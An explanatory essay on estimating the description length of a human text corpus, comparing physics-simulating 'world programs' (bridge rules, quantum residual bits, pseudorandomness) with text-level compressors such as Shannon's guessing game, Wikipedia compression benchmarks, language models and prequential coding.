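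The ideal block shows how short the rule might be, but an actual rule could be much longer. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, proposes a way for an artificial agent to reason about itself as part of the physical world. For an agent that observes through a device such as a camera, they expect the bridge rule to be more complex than the laws of physics. In an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy calls the translation from quantum fields to what a camera or an eye will see "something monstrous", in contrast to the elegance of physical theories.

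Neither source counts the bits. The table shows the result if the bridge rule is twice as long as the laws. That ratio is arbitrary, but it loosely follows Kosoy and Appel's judgement. The table leaves out the starting state, on the assumption that a short rule describes it.

| Part of the program | Lower estimate (bits) | Higher estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, from Hutter's guess | 16,000 | 160,000 |
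| Location index, from coordinates | 419 | 821 |
| Bridge rule, at twice the laws | 32,000 | 320,000 |
| Total | 48,419 | 480,821 |

The higher total is about 60 kilobytes, roughly the size of a short book in plain text. The location index hardly affects it. A large error in the estimate would have to come from the laws, the starting state or the bridge rule, and there is least evidence about the bridge rule.

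### Are bridge rules ad hoc?

One objection is that the bridge rule is an arbitrary addition to the theory. Physics describes fields and particles, but the predictor receives characters, so somebody apparently has to supply a link between them. The predictor's designer can't fix this link in advance, because they don't know the true physics or exactly how text depends on it.

A Solomonoff predictor's mixture contains every program, including every program that computes the state S(t) of a simulated world at time t and then applies some function f to it. This function f is the bridge rule, which links the simulated world to the text. The predictor eliminates programs whose f extracts the wrong characters, so a designer does not need to supply the rule. The rule is ordinary code, and the predictor does not distinguish it from the rest of the program.

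This answers the charge that bridge rules are ad hoc, but it does not establish how long they are. People usually justify preferring short programs by noting that the world seems to follow simple laws. Kosoy and Appel point out that a description of the world from one observer's position is not simple in that way, because it must also include the bridge rule. Short laws are therefore weak evidence that the whole program is short.

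Kosoy and Appel consider the objection that this hardly matters, since a learner soon picks up even a considerable amount of extra data. For an ideal predictor, the objection seems right. By Solomonoff's bound, a bridge rule of 320,000 bits adds at most about 222,000 to the limit on the total squared error, and the limit holds for a text of any length. Kosoy and Appel reply that practical learning methods can slow down far more than proportionally as the description gets longer. Their example is an agent that has to guess a password, where every extra digit multiplies the number of possibilities. This is a problem for a learner with limited resources, but it does not change which program is shortest.

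They also complain that bridge rules let strange hypotheses be described in too few bits. If someone throws a towel over a camera, all its pixels turn black. "All pixels are black" is a very short description of an observation, so it takes few bits to add a clause that changes a constant of physics whenever this happens. The clause is bizarre as physics, because it makes a fundamental law depend on whether a towel covers a particular camera.

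An equivalent clause for text might be that the laws of physics change after the corpus first contains a certain ten-letter word. Specifying the word takes 47 bits if all letters are equally likely. Describing the change takes a few more, so the altered program would have less than 2^(−47) of the original's weight. An ideal predictor can include such programs with little harm to its predictions, although there are many of them and none is a reasonable theory of the world.

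Kosoy and Appel try to do without bridge rules. In their theory, a hypothesis describes both the physical world and the results of computations. They then use a mathematical operation called the bridge transform to determine which computations the physical world carries out. An agent can use this to look for places where its own source code is running, and it should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there.

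This method doesn't obviously apply to the corpus. An agent can search for its own source code, which is a definite target, but a file of human writing has no source code. The program could search for the opening characters of the corpus instead, though it would still need a rule for recognising characters in physical states.

### An address as long as the text

The program can search for the text's opening characters instead of storing its coordinates. This saves very few bits, because the search string has to be long enough to exclude every other place in the simulated world, which takes about as many bits as the address. But once the program has found the beginning of the corpus, it can usually read the rest without further instructions. In a physical world, a book's first page is usually followed by its second wherever it occurs, because nearly every copy has the same origin.

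In Hutter's string of all the binary numbers, written one after another, by contrast, finding the first page gives no information about the second. The string is a binary version of Champernowne's number, a normal number in which every possible continuation follows any given opening equally often. To find a copy that continues correctly, the search string has to include the second page as well, and eventually the whole corpus.

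Specifying a text by its coordinates doesn't shorten the description either. At eight bits per letter, a three-letter word has 24 bits and first appears somewhere around position 2^24, which takes about 24 bits to write. A corpus of 10^13 bits would first appear around position 2^(10^13), so its address would be about as long as the corpus. A short program can compute either from the other, so they have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity, and the compressed address would be about as long as the compressed corpus.

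This "universe" has much shorter laws than the Standard Model, but Hutter calls it "a theory of nothing" because all the information is in the address. The same could happen less visibly in a world program with real physics, if the location index or the bridge rule contained a disguised copy of the text. One way to detect this is to extend the corpus and recalculate the address. If the corpus is a file stored in a simulated world, doubling its length leaves its 821-bit starting address unchanged and adds about one bit to specify the length. In the string of all binary numbers, doubling the corpus also doubles the length of the address.

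## How many bits do chance and history add?

If physics is probabilistic, a world program needs residual bits to output the corpus, even with the right laws, location index and bridge rule. Quantum theory gives the probabilities of different outcomes but doesn't determine which one occurs, so the program computes a distribution over histories and, through the bridge rule, a distribution over texts. The residual bits specify which of those texts is the actual corpus.

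Hutter includes these bits in his rule for choosing between theories. Let Q(u) be the probability that a theory gives to a complete history u of the universe, and S(text | u) the probability of reading the text from that history. The probability of the text is then

P(text) = the sum of S(text | u) · Q(u) over all histories u,

and the best theory has the smallest total of

Length(Q) + Length(S) + |log₂ P(text)|.

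The first two terms give the fixed number of bits, and the third gives the number of residual bits. A correct deterministic theory gives the text a probability of 1 and needs no residual bits. But all modern candidates for a theory of everything are probabilistic, and Hutter says quantum randomness adds "huge additive constants" to otherwise quite elegant theories.

Text-level programs can't avoid these bits either. According to Hutter, if the observations really are a random sample from P, then a code based on P is very probably the shortest possible. Kraft's inequality makes this more exact. If some program at least k bits shorter than −log₂ P(text) outputs a text, then that text has a probability of at most 2^(−k) · 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^(−K) for all texts add up to at most 1, so the chance that the actual text has such a short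 program is at most 2^(−k). For k = 20, that is less than one in a million. If the chances in physics are real, every kind of program needs at least the residual bits of the true physical distribution, give or take a few bits.

### A record of 1,000 quantum coin flips

*Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* describes a quantum coin, a photon that hits a semi-transparent mirror and is either transmitted (T) or reflected (R). Suppose that both outcomes are equally likely and a text records 1,000 of them as a string of Ts and Rs. The laws of physics give every such string a probability of 2^(−1000), so the world program needs 1,000 residual bits. A text-level program that gives each letter a probability of 1/2 also needs 1,000, so including the optics in the world program doesn't reduce the number of residual bits.

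If the mirror transmits 90% of the photons, simulating it saves about 5 bits out of 474. An efficient code takes 0.469 bits per photon on average, or 469 bits for the whole record. The world program can compute the 90% from the mirror's thickness and material, but a text-level program has to estimate it from the record, which adds about ½ log₂ 1000, or 5 bits.

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics seems to remove the need for the residual bits. It holds that every possible outcome occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. The wave function, which describes all the branches, evolves deterministically, and Schmidhuber points out that a very short program can compute it. Such a program needs no bits to specify chance outcomes because it computes every branch.

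But this program contains 2^1000 different records of the photons, and the corpus contains only one. To output the right record, the program must specify a branch. Each branch has a weight, the square of a number called its amplitude, and an efficient code specifies a branch of weight w in −log₂ w bits. Every branch here has a weight of 2^(−1000), so specifying one takes 1,000 bits, as many as before. *Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* makes the related point that, if many worlds exist, "the photon is T" means "in this world the photon is T", and the program needs the 1,000 bits to specify which world that is.

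The weights matter when the outcomes are not equally likely. With the 90% mirror there are still 2^1000 branches, so numbering them one by one would take 1,000 bits instead of 469. To get the shorter code, the program has to include the Born rule, which turns amplitudes into probabilities, and a procedure for dividing the wave function into branches. There is no agreed way to write this procedure. It may be short, but it adds a fixed number of bits to the program, and a program that computes only the wave function leaves it out.

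Schmidhuber describes the branches as many separate programs whose outputs agree for a time and then differ, rather than as one universe that splits. This doesn't change the number of bits, since each program has to contain or generate its own sequence of outcomes.

### Only the history that affects the text counts

Chance events that make no difference to the text take no bits, because P(text) is a sum over histories. If the program had to specify every chance event in the history of the universe, it would be much too long, since there are far more of them than any text could record.

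Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 flips with the equal mirror, and the text reports only the first 100. The text agrees with 2^900 histories, each with a probability of 2^(−1000), so their total probability is 2^(−100). The text therefore takes 100 residual bits, however many other flips the laboratory makes. If the text instead reports only that exactly 500 of the 1,000 photons passed through, its probability is about 2.5%, and it takes 5.3 residual bits.

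This removes much of the difficulty raised by the estimate that finding the Earth takes as much information as listing the positions of all its atoms, because the program doesn't have to find our exact Earth. It adds up all the histories that produce the corpus, regardless of what happens to the dust on Mars in each one. A deterministic program can achieve something similar by choosing convenient values for events that don't matter, such as having all 900 unreported photons transmitted.

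The sum also changes the meaning of the location index. In a probabilistic universe, the Sun's position depends on chance, and the writers live somewhere else in many of the histories that produce the same text. If the laws treat all places alike, the program could omit the location index and look for the text at the origin of its coordinates. But P(text) would then be much smaller, because the text is very unlikely to occur at any particular place. The residual bits would increase by about the number of bits the index had used, so the total would hardly change.

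Extremely rare events can take few bits to specify. If only one planet in 10^30 ever developed writing, picking out such a planet would add about 100 bits to the description. The number of residual bits becomes large only when a text depends on a great many separate accidents.

### From molecules to coin tosses

Albrecht and Phillips (2012) claim in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* that every successful practical use of probability, including everyday guesses about coins and dice, ultimately depends on quantum fluctuations that physical processes have amplified. If so, quantum effects could have considerable influence on what people write, even though these effects largely average out in objects the size of a person.

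Their main evidence is a calculation about colliding balls. Quantum mechanics limits how precisely a ball can have both a position and a sideways momentum, so the point where two balls will meet is always somewhat uncertain. Each collision multiplies this uncertainty by about 1 + 2l/r, where r is the radius of a ball and l is the average distance it travels between collisions. For billiard balls with a radius of 2.9 cm that travel a metre between collisions, the initial uncertainty is only 5.1 × 10^(−17) metres, but every collision multiplies it by 70. After eight collisions it is as large as the ball, and quantum mechanics no longer determines which ball will be hit next. Bumper cars take 25 collisions to reach this point. For water molecules the formula gives 0.6 collisions, so quantum uncertainty dominates from the start.

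Albrecht and Phillips apply this result to a coin toss. The timing of signals in human nerves varies by about a millisecond. Earlier research attributes this to random changes in the number of open ion channels, the protein pores through which nerve cells pass electric charge. Jostling water molecules cause these changes, so the variation in timing should be quantum in origin too. If the hand moves at 5 metres per second and adds another 5 metres per second to the coin's speed, the flight time is uncertain by about 0.7 milliseconds. For a coin one centimetre across, that is an uncertainty of about half a turn, enough to make the result completely unpredictable.

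They call this a plausibility argument and admit that it probably neglects significant factors. One such factor is the size of the coin. By the same formula, a coin 2.4 cm across spins more slowly, and its uncertainty is only about a fifth of a turn, so the result would be partly predictable.

Every writer's nerves have the same noise, but the calculation doesn't show how often it changes a word. A key pressed a millisecond late usually produces the same letter, and histories that differ only in this way all contribute to the same P(text). Noise is more likely to matter when a writer hesitates between two synonyms or makes a typing mistake. Its effects could also grow over decades, because a chance event that changes who meets whom can change who is born, and therefore what gets written.

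The physicist Sean Carroll proposed a counterexample to the claim that all useful probabilities are quantum. People can bet on the millionth digit of π as if it were random, although no quantum event affects it. Albrecht and Phillips reply that the outcome of such bets depends entirely on which digits people choose, and that the choice comes from human neurons or from something like a roulette wheel. Similarly, if a text names a random position among the first million digits and then gives the digit, the position adds about 20 bits to the description length and the digit adds none, since both a world program and a text-level program can compute it.

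Albrecht and Phillips acknowledge that other physicists use purely classical probabilities, which express ignorance of a definite state. The difference affects description length less than it seems to, because in a deterministic world the starting state would already contain the details that we call chance, and the program would have to specify them there. The program would need fewer bits only if a short rule generated those details.

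### Words, names and dates

Much of what a text contains can't be derived from the laws of physics alone. English speakers say "dog" and French speakers say "chien" because of how their languages happened to develop. Spellings, personal names and the dates of battles are similar accidents. The laws allow many histories in which these details differ, so a program that simulates physics needs extra bits to specify them.

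*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) gives a rough idea of the scale. It estimates how many bits an adult English speaker has learned about the language by comparing a learner's uncertainty before any learning with the uncertainty that remains afterward.

| Kind of knowledge | Low estimate (bits) | Best guess (bits) | High estimate (bits) |
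|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Word forms | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Word frequencies | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

Word meanings make up almost all of the total. The best guess assumes 40,000 words and idioms, each with a position in a space of 300 dimensions of meaning, at one bit per dimension. The low estimate assumes that learners already have 40,000 concepts and only need to match them with words. There are 40,000! ways to do this, and specifying one takes 553,809 bits. For word frequencies, Mollica and Piantadosi asked 251 people which of two words was more common. They were right 76.6% of the time, as expected if people distinguish about four levels of frequency, which takes two bits per word. The figure for syntax comes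 from the number of ways to parse 111 textbook sentences.

Not all of these bits describe accidents. A word for water exists because there is water and people need it, and a world program could predict that. The sound of the word is much more arbitrary. The best guess allows ten bits for each word form, which may be too low here. If a program uses a single distribution for 40,000 different forms, they take at least log₂ 40,000, or 15.3 bits, each on average. It could save some of these bits by deriving "unhappy" from "happy". The high estimate of 640,000 bits is therefore reasonable for the forms of one language, and it already exceeds the higher estimate of the world program's entire fixed overhead, 480,821 bits.

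A world program needs roughly as many bits to specify English words as a text-level program, which can store them in advance in a 640,000-bit dictionary. The world program doesn't need a dictionary, but it needs extra residual bits as each new word appears in the text, because the laws of physics allow a vast number of possible languages and English has only a small share of the probability.

In the inequality F < c + dn, the dictionary increases c, the length of the text-level program. But it also makes the early text easier to predict than under the true physical distribution, which still gives weight to other languages. The loss per character is therefore negative in the early text, which lowers the average loss d and cancels most of the increase in c. The world program gains an advantage over the text-level program only where physics, biology or earlier history makes some words more likely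 than the text-level program's own rules do.

Names and dates work the same way. An arbitrary day within the last 5,000 years takes 21 bits to specify. A world program needs 21 bits for the date of a battle the first time the corpus reveals it, or fewer if other events have already narrowed it down, and almost none when later texts repeat it. The program can compute the date of an eclipse from the motions of the Earth and Moon, but a text-level program with a routine for these motions needs just as few bits for that date.

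Mollica and Piantadosi leave out knowledge such as which words tend to follow each other, how context affects meaning, and how individual speakers talk. Their total also covers only one language and excludes the facts that people write about. Even so, accidents of this kind are a small part of a large corpus, since 12.5 million bits spread over 10^12 characters is little more than 0.00001 bits per character.

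New accidents add many more bits because they keep happening. Suppose that real chance contributes 0.1 bits per character, a number chosen only for illustration. A corpus of 10^12 characters would then need 10^11 residual bits, more than 200,000 times the higher estimate of the fixed bit count. Measuring how well programs compress text can put an upper limit on the true figure but cannot separate chance from patterns that nobody has found.

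### What if the randomness is only apparent?

Schmidhuber thinks that the universe may contain no real randomness. In his example of a "pseudorandom universe", the noise that helps to determine each new state comes from a short deterministic subroutine whose output looks random, like the digits of π. On this view, events such as the decay of a neutron follow a pattern that physicists have not yet discovered. He predicts that this pattern connects events that seem unrelated, perhaps over great distances, and recommends looking for it in data on radioactive decay.

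If he is right, the residual bits disappear. In the illustration above, the world program would be 10^11 bits shorter, containing only the fixed part and the generator. A program of perhaps 60 kilobytes could output all 10^12 characters exactly, including typing mistakes. Hutter agrees that finding the generator would make the complete theory significantly shorter, and says it would let us predict every apparently random quantum event.

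A text-level program would have great difficulty matching this. It could include the same generator, but the generator's output determines how molecules move, and only a program that simulates the molecules can compute which words result. This would be by far the best case for the world program.

Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, describes a program of this kind that generates one person's conscious experience instead of a text. The program has much the same structure as Hutter's pair of programs. Leuenberger assumes that simple rules determine every physical event, so the program needs no part that supplies random outcomes.

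A deterministic world program would have to be exactly right, however, because it computes only one history and could no longer add up many histories that lead to the same text. A small error in a constant of nature or in the generator's starting value would probably produce a universe without our corpus. If finding the right history required searching through a huge number of starting values, specifying the successful one would take about as many bits as the generator saved. The generator therefore saves bits only if the correct starting value is also short.

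Schmidhuber supports his view by arguing that any particular history containing true noise has a very low prior probability. This is correct, but there are very many such histories. Each of the 2^1000 possible records of 1,000 photons has a tiny probability under the laws, but their probabilities add up to 1. Schmidhuber accepts that, under one of the distributions he considers, an observer could well be in one of the most complex universes. His prediction about neutrons relies on a different distribution, which favours fast programs as well as short ones.

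Quantum theory also raises a more direct objection. Landsman (2020), in *Indeterminism and Undecidability*, considers an endless sequence of fair quantum coin flips. Quantum mechanics predicts that the sequence will almost surely be "1-random", meaning that no program can shorten any of its initial segments by more than some fixed number of bits. The output of a pseudorandom generator doesn't have this property. Landsman concludes that deterministic theories cannot fully reproduce quantum mechanics, although he acknowledges that his definition of determinism is stronger than usual. If he is right, Schmidhuber's universe would have to depart from quantum mechanics somewhere, but his argument doesn't rule that out.

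*Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable (2016)* identifies another problem with the idea that the universe is pseudorandom. Measurements on widely separated particles can be correlated in ways that no local mechanism explains. If a deterministic, computable process produced these correlations, they could in principle be used to send signals between the distant measurements. Physicists have never observed such signalling, perhaps because nobody knows the pseudorandom generator.

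Experiments can't easily settle whether an algorithm generates quantum outcomes. In *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability*, Calude, Dinneen and colleagues (2010) claim that no algorithm can exactly reproduce quantum randomness. But a program can reproduce any finite record by storing it, so tests on finite data can support this claim only indirectly. Barrett and Huttegger argue in *Quantum Randomness and Underdetermination* that even an ideal observer might never have any evidence that quantum outcomes are random. Failing to find a generator is also weak evidence that none exists because, as Schmidhuber notes, missing data can hide even a simple pattern. For example, it is hard to tell from 7, 19, 54 and 57 alone that they come from a list of the numbers from 1 to 100.

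The universal predictor includes world programs that store the outcomes of apparently random events and world programs that compute them with a generator. If the generator and its starting value take g bits, the program that uses them is shorter once the text depends on more than about g bits of apparent chance.

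## How far do regularities in the text itself compress it?

Nobody has run a program that produces human text by simulating the physical world, but programs that compress text using its own regularities exist, and we can measure their length. The best ones store a billion bytes of Wikipedia in about an eleventh of the space, including the decompressor, without computing any physical history.

### Shannon's guessing game

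The first good measurements of the predictability of English used people instead of programs. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked a subject to guess an unfamiliar passage one symbol at a time, using 27 symbols (the letters and the space). After each wrong guess, the subject learned the correct symbol and went on to the next. In one passage of 129 symbols, the subject guessed 89 correctly, or 69%. Most errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables.

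Shannon noticed that the record of guesses, with a dash for every correct guess and the actual letter for every wrong one, contains the whole passage. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses, could use it to restore the text. The twin acts as a decompressor, and the record is the compressed file. But the twin has read English for a lifetime, and the length of the record doesn't include that knowledge. Shannon suggested replacing the twin with a list of the best guess after every possible sequence of N letters. For N = 100, the list would have about 10^143 entries.

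Shannon had the subject keep guessing each letter until it was right, so that he could convert the guesses into bits. The subject worked through a hundred short samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and could consult a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies. In a similar test, the subject knew the preceding 100 letters and guessed the next one on the first try 80 times out of 100.

Let q_i be the share of letters that took i guesses, and F the average uncertainty about the next letter, in bits. Shannon proved that, for an ideal guesser,

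the sum of i · (q_i − q_(i+1)) · log₂ i ≤ F ≤ − the sum of q_i · log₂ q_i.

Suppose that the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess the other 20%. The uncertainty is greatest, at 0.72 bits per letter, if every letter is an 80–20 choice. It is smallest, at an average of 0.4 bits per letter, if 60% of the letters are certain and the rest are even choices between two letters. Both cases produce the same record of guesses, so the record can only place the uncertainty between 0.4 and 0.72 bits per letter.

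Shannon's bounds on the entropy of English are 3.19 and 4.03 bits per character when the guesser knows no earlier letters. They fall to 0.6 and 1.3 bits when the guesser knows 100 earlier letters, compared with 4.75 bits for symbols chosen at random. Shannon warned that these figures contain considerable sampling error. He proved the lower bound only for ideal guessers, but rough calculations convinced him that it also held for his subjects. Newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were generally somewhat harder to guess than ordinary literary prose.

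More guessing would not close the gap between the two bounds, as Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, point out. They had subjects bet on the next symbol instead, at odds that pay 27 times the stake. Someone who puts a fraction b of their capital on the right symbol multiplies the capital by 27b. If S_n is the capital after n symbols, starting from 1, the estimate is

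(1 − (1/n) · log₂₇ S_n) · log₂ 27 bits per symbol.

For example, if the capital grows by a factor of 27^70 over 100 symbols, the estimate is 0.3 × 4.75, or about 1.43 bits per symbol. The stakes work as probabilities, and the formula gives the length of a code based on them, so betting and compression programs measure the same quantity.

By 1996 a statistical language model had reached 1.22 bits per character, according to *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*. That is within Shannon's range, which was too wide to show whether programs predicted text as well as people did.

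### A billion bytes of Wikipedia

Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by the compressed size of enwik9, the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia dump from March 2006, plus the size of a zipped copy of the decompressor. Because the decompressor counts, a program can't improve its rank by just moving the text into it. The total is a description length for enwik9, except that it leaves out the software needed to unzip and run the decompressor.

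Marcus Hutter, whose rule for comparing theories counts bits in the same way, funds a prize for compressing the same file under tighter limits. The main limits are no graphics processors, restricted memory and disk space, and no network access (Fraser 2026, *The Hutter Prize*). The latest award listed on the prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, went to Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in 2024 for a total of 110,793,128 bytes. Later submissions include *cmix-obias*, whose published description gives no total.

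The benchmark allows more computing power, and its ranking changed quickly in 2026. A program called nncp led Mahoney's table in March. In September a new entry by Tommy He took second place. *tufazip* (He, 2026) describes that entry and a later, slightly smaller version. The later version was 13th by the benchmark's 19 November update, according to Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*. The smallest total in that article is 89.35 million bytes, for cmix-neif 2.0.

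| Program | Total size, decompressor included (bytes) | Bits per byte of text |
|---|---|---|
| gzip 1.3.5 | 322,630,796 | 2.58 |
| zpaq 6.42 | 142,257,365 | 1.14 |
| fx2-cmix (Hutter Prize, 2024) | 110,793,128 | 0.89 |
| nncp v3.2 | 107,261,318 | 0.86 |
| tufazip | 105,388,353 | 0.84 |
| cmix-neif 2.0 | 89,350,000 (rounded) | 0.71 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with Shannon's, because enwik9 has capital letters, punctuation, numbers and a lot of formatting code. Some of this is much easier to predict than prose, and some is harder.

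gzip, the familiar general-purpose program, replaces repeated strings with references to earlier occurrences and gives common symbols shorter codes. A better method, which dates from 1984, counts which characters have followed the current context so far and falls back on shorter contexts when it meets something new. The prize winners go further with context mixing. Many small predictors each estimate the next bit from a different context, such as the last few characters or the current word, and a mixer gives more influence to those that have recently done well.

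Orav and Knoll's winning program, *fx2-cmix*, added language processing to an earlier winner and reordered the articles. Reordering helps because a program that learns as it goes predicts an article better just after processing a similar one. All twelve programs ahead of tufazip in November combined hand-built predictors of this kind with a transformer, the type of neural network used in current language models.

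The zipped decompressor for zpaq takes 4,760 bytes, or 38,080 bits, which is less than the lower estimate for the fixed part of a world program. It is too small to hold the contents of an encyclopedia, yet zpaq removes 86% of the file. The Hutter Prize's page predicts that the ultimate compressor of Wikipedia would have to "understand" all human knowledge. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, a 2026 proposal for a successor, objects that predicting a frozen encyclopedia "mostly tests local textual regularities". The results so far favour the second view for the easy part of the compression. They don't show how many of the remaining bits could be saved with more knowledge of the articles' subjects.

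### Language models as compressors

Arithmetic coding compresses text using a language model's probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It assigns each possible text an interval between 0 and 1 whose width is the text's probability P. Each token narrows the interval, and a binary number inside the final interval identifies the text in about −log₂ P bits. Developers train language models by minimising the average of this bit count, as Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence*.

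The relation also holds in the other direction if the compressor preserves the order of its inputs. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) proves that next-token predictors are equivalent to such compressors, up to an additive gap of 2 in their error. The condition matters if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In the earlier example of a product followed by its two prime factors, a compressor that sees the whole text can store only the primes and avoid factoring the product. With unlimited computing time, the difference disappears.

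*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) made the connection well known. It showed that a large model trained mainly on text could compress enwik9 to about 8% of its original size. That figure excludes the size of the model, which has 70 billion parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). At two bytes per parameter, the model would take 140 gigabytes, 140 times the size of the uncompressed file. The paper also reports the result with the model's size included.

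Greene repeated the comparison with Qwen3, a series of models from 2025, on texts that appeared a year after the models did. The models could therefore hardly have memorised them. For one megabyte of news articles, the results in bits per byte are:

| Compressor | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.03 | – |
| zstd | 2.47 | – |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.80 | 4,801 |
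| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.66 | 32,001 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.60 | 112,001 |

James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, written in an invented mixture of languages, still took the largest model 1.87 bits per byte without weights.

The size of the weights matters less as the text grows. At one byte per parameter, the smallest model takes 4.8 billion bits and saves 1.67 bits per byte over zstd, so Greene finds that it makes up for its size after about 2.88 gigabytes of text. By the same arithmetic, the largest model needs about 530 gigabytes to overtake the smallest, because it saves only another 0.2 bits per byte. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* gives the extreme example of a model that is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte, which makes up for its extra size after about 800 terabytes.

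Other recent results also depend on what the compressed size includes. Tsai (2026) reports an adjusted rate of about 18% on enwik9, or 1.44 bits per byte, using existing models without further training. This is worse than zpaq. Wizwand's *Lossless Compression on alice29.txt (test)* lists 17,458 bytes for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* with the program Nacrith, a little over half the size that cmix achieves. A file that small cannot include the weights of the language model Nacrith uses, and *Alice* may well have been in that model's training data.

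Compression results that leave out the model's weights measure how many bits identify a text for somebody who already has the model, just as Shannon's record of guesses identified a passage for the guesser's identical twin. A program that outputs the corpus with no input must also contain the model or generate it. If storing the weights is the only way to do this, a text-level program that predicts well must be billions of bits long.

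### Learning while decompressing

A technique called prequential coding avoids storing the weights. The decompressor trains the model itself, on the text that it has already recovered. It works as follows:

1. The compressor and the decompressor start with identical untrained networks, which a short program generates from the same fixed seed.
2. The compressor's network gives probabilities for the next piece of text, and the compressor encodes the actual piece in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it received.
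3. The decompressor's network gives the same probabilities, so the decompressor can recover the piece from those bits.
4. Both sides train their networks on that piece in exactly the same way, so the two networks remain identical.
5. They repeat this for the next piece until the text ends.

The total length is the sum of the losses during training plus the length of the program that sets up and trains the network, so it does not depend directly on the number of weights.

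A very small learner shows how this works. Its texts contain only the letters A and B, and its model is a single number, the probability of A. It starts at 1/2 and afterwards sets the probability of A to (number of As so far + 1)/(number of letters so far + 2). For the text AAABAAAA:

| Letter | Probability given to it | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| A | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| A | 3/4 | 0.42 |
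| B | 1/5 | 2.32 |
| A | 4/6 | 0.58 |
| A | 5/7 | 0.49 |
| A | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| A | 7/9 | 0.36 |
| Total | 1/72 | 6.17 |

A coder given the proportion of As in advance, seven letters in eight, would need only 4.35 bits. But the decompressor would need the proportion too, and specifying one of the nine possible numbers of As takes 3.17 bits, which brings the total to 7.52. The learner needs fewer bits than that, without storing anything about the text in advance. Its predictions are worse at the beginning, which takes extra bits, but the number of extra bits grows slowly with the length of the text. For 1,000 letters with 875 As, the learner needs only about 5.3 bits more than the coder given the proportion.

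He's program applies this method to a network of 163 million parameters. At one byte each, the trained weights would take 163 megabytes, but the entire package, including the decompressor, takes only 105.39. The package contains a 4.33-megabyte starter model, which counts toward the benchmark total. The decompressor copies the starter's two trained layers into twelve and continues training all of them as it recovers the text. An earlier version without a starter came to 105.98 megabytes, so the method works almost as well from an untrained network. The compressor and decompressor must carry out every calculation identically, which takes more than a week on two Nvidia B200 processors.

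The number of weights is a poor measure of what a network has learned. The rule of ½ log₂ n bits per parameter, which gave 20 bits for each constant of physics, would assign this network about 2.4 billion bits, or 305 megabytes, nearly three times the size of the whole package. The rule assumes that the data determine each parameter separately, but many different settings of a large network's weights give almost the same predictions.

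The saving can be much larger for a long corpus. Suppose that a corpus has 10^12 characters and that a network with 10^11 one-byte weights predicts it at 0.60 bits per character after training. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Storing the trained network takes 8 × 10^11 bits and the text another 6 × 10^11, for a total of 1.4 × 10^12. If the average loss during prequential coding is 1.5 bits per character over the first 1% of the corpus, 0.9 over the next 9% and 0.62 over the rest, the total is 6.54 × 10^11 bits, less than half as much. That is 5.4 × 10^10 bits more than the text would take at 0.60 bits per character throughout, because the network predicts less accurately while it is still learning.

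The program that does the learning may be short. Greene says that a few hundred lines of code are enough to run a language model, and the instructions for training one needn't be much longer. In Mahoney's table, the zipped source code of a neural compressor called tensorflow-compress is 55,283 bytes, or about 442,000 bits. It relies on TensorFlow, a large software library, so a version that ran directly on a reference machine could be longer. But most of such a library exists to make calculations fast and convenient, which doesn't matter when only the program's length counts.

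So a text-level program can predict with billions of weights and still be short. In the inequality F < c + dn, this keeps c, the length of the program, small, and the bits used for learning count toward d, the average loss per character. A world program also needs some of those bits to encode new words and names.

The break-even calculations for pretrained models are also less of an obstacle here, because they apply to a model that learns from one body of text and then compresses another. The corpus is all the writing that the program has to output, so it already includes the text that trains the network.

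### Facts and vocabulary

How many bits learning takes would be easy to estimate if a text-level program could at some point finish learning. Shannon's bounds kept falling as his subject saw more of the text, and Shannon thought that structure across paragraphs and chapters might lower them further. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's data and conjectured that the uncertainty about the next letter falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of letters already known. The total information in a text would then grow only as the square root of its length, so a text 100 times as long would contain ten times as much.

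The conjecture extrapolates from 100 letters to whole libraries, and Shannon's numbers don't fit it very closely. Across his table, the upper bound falls by a factor of about 3 and the lower bound by about 5, whereas an inverse square root would give a factor of 10. In its original form, the conjecture also implies that long texts compress to almost zero bits per character, which can't be right if real chance keeps affecting what people write.

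A weaker form of the conjecture allows for chance. It says that a text of n characters contains about

h · n + A · n^β bits,

where h is a constant number of bits per character, A is another constant and β lies between 0 and 1. The second term comes from regularities that persist through the text and that a reader has to learn. For a source with a fixed number of unknown parameters, this term would grow only as the logarithm of n. A power of n means that there is always substantially more to learn.

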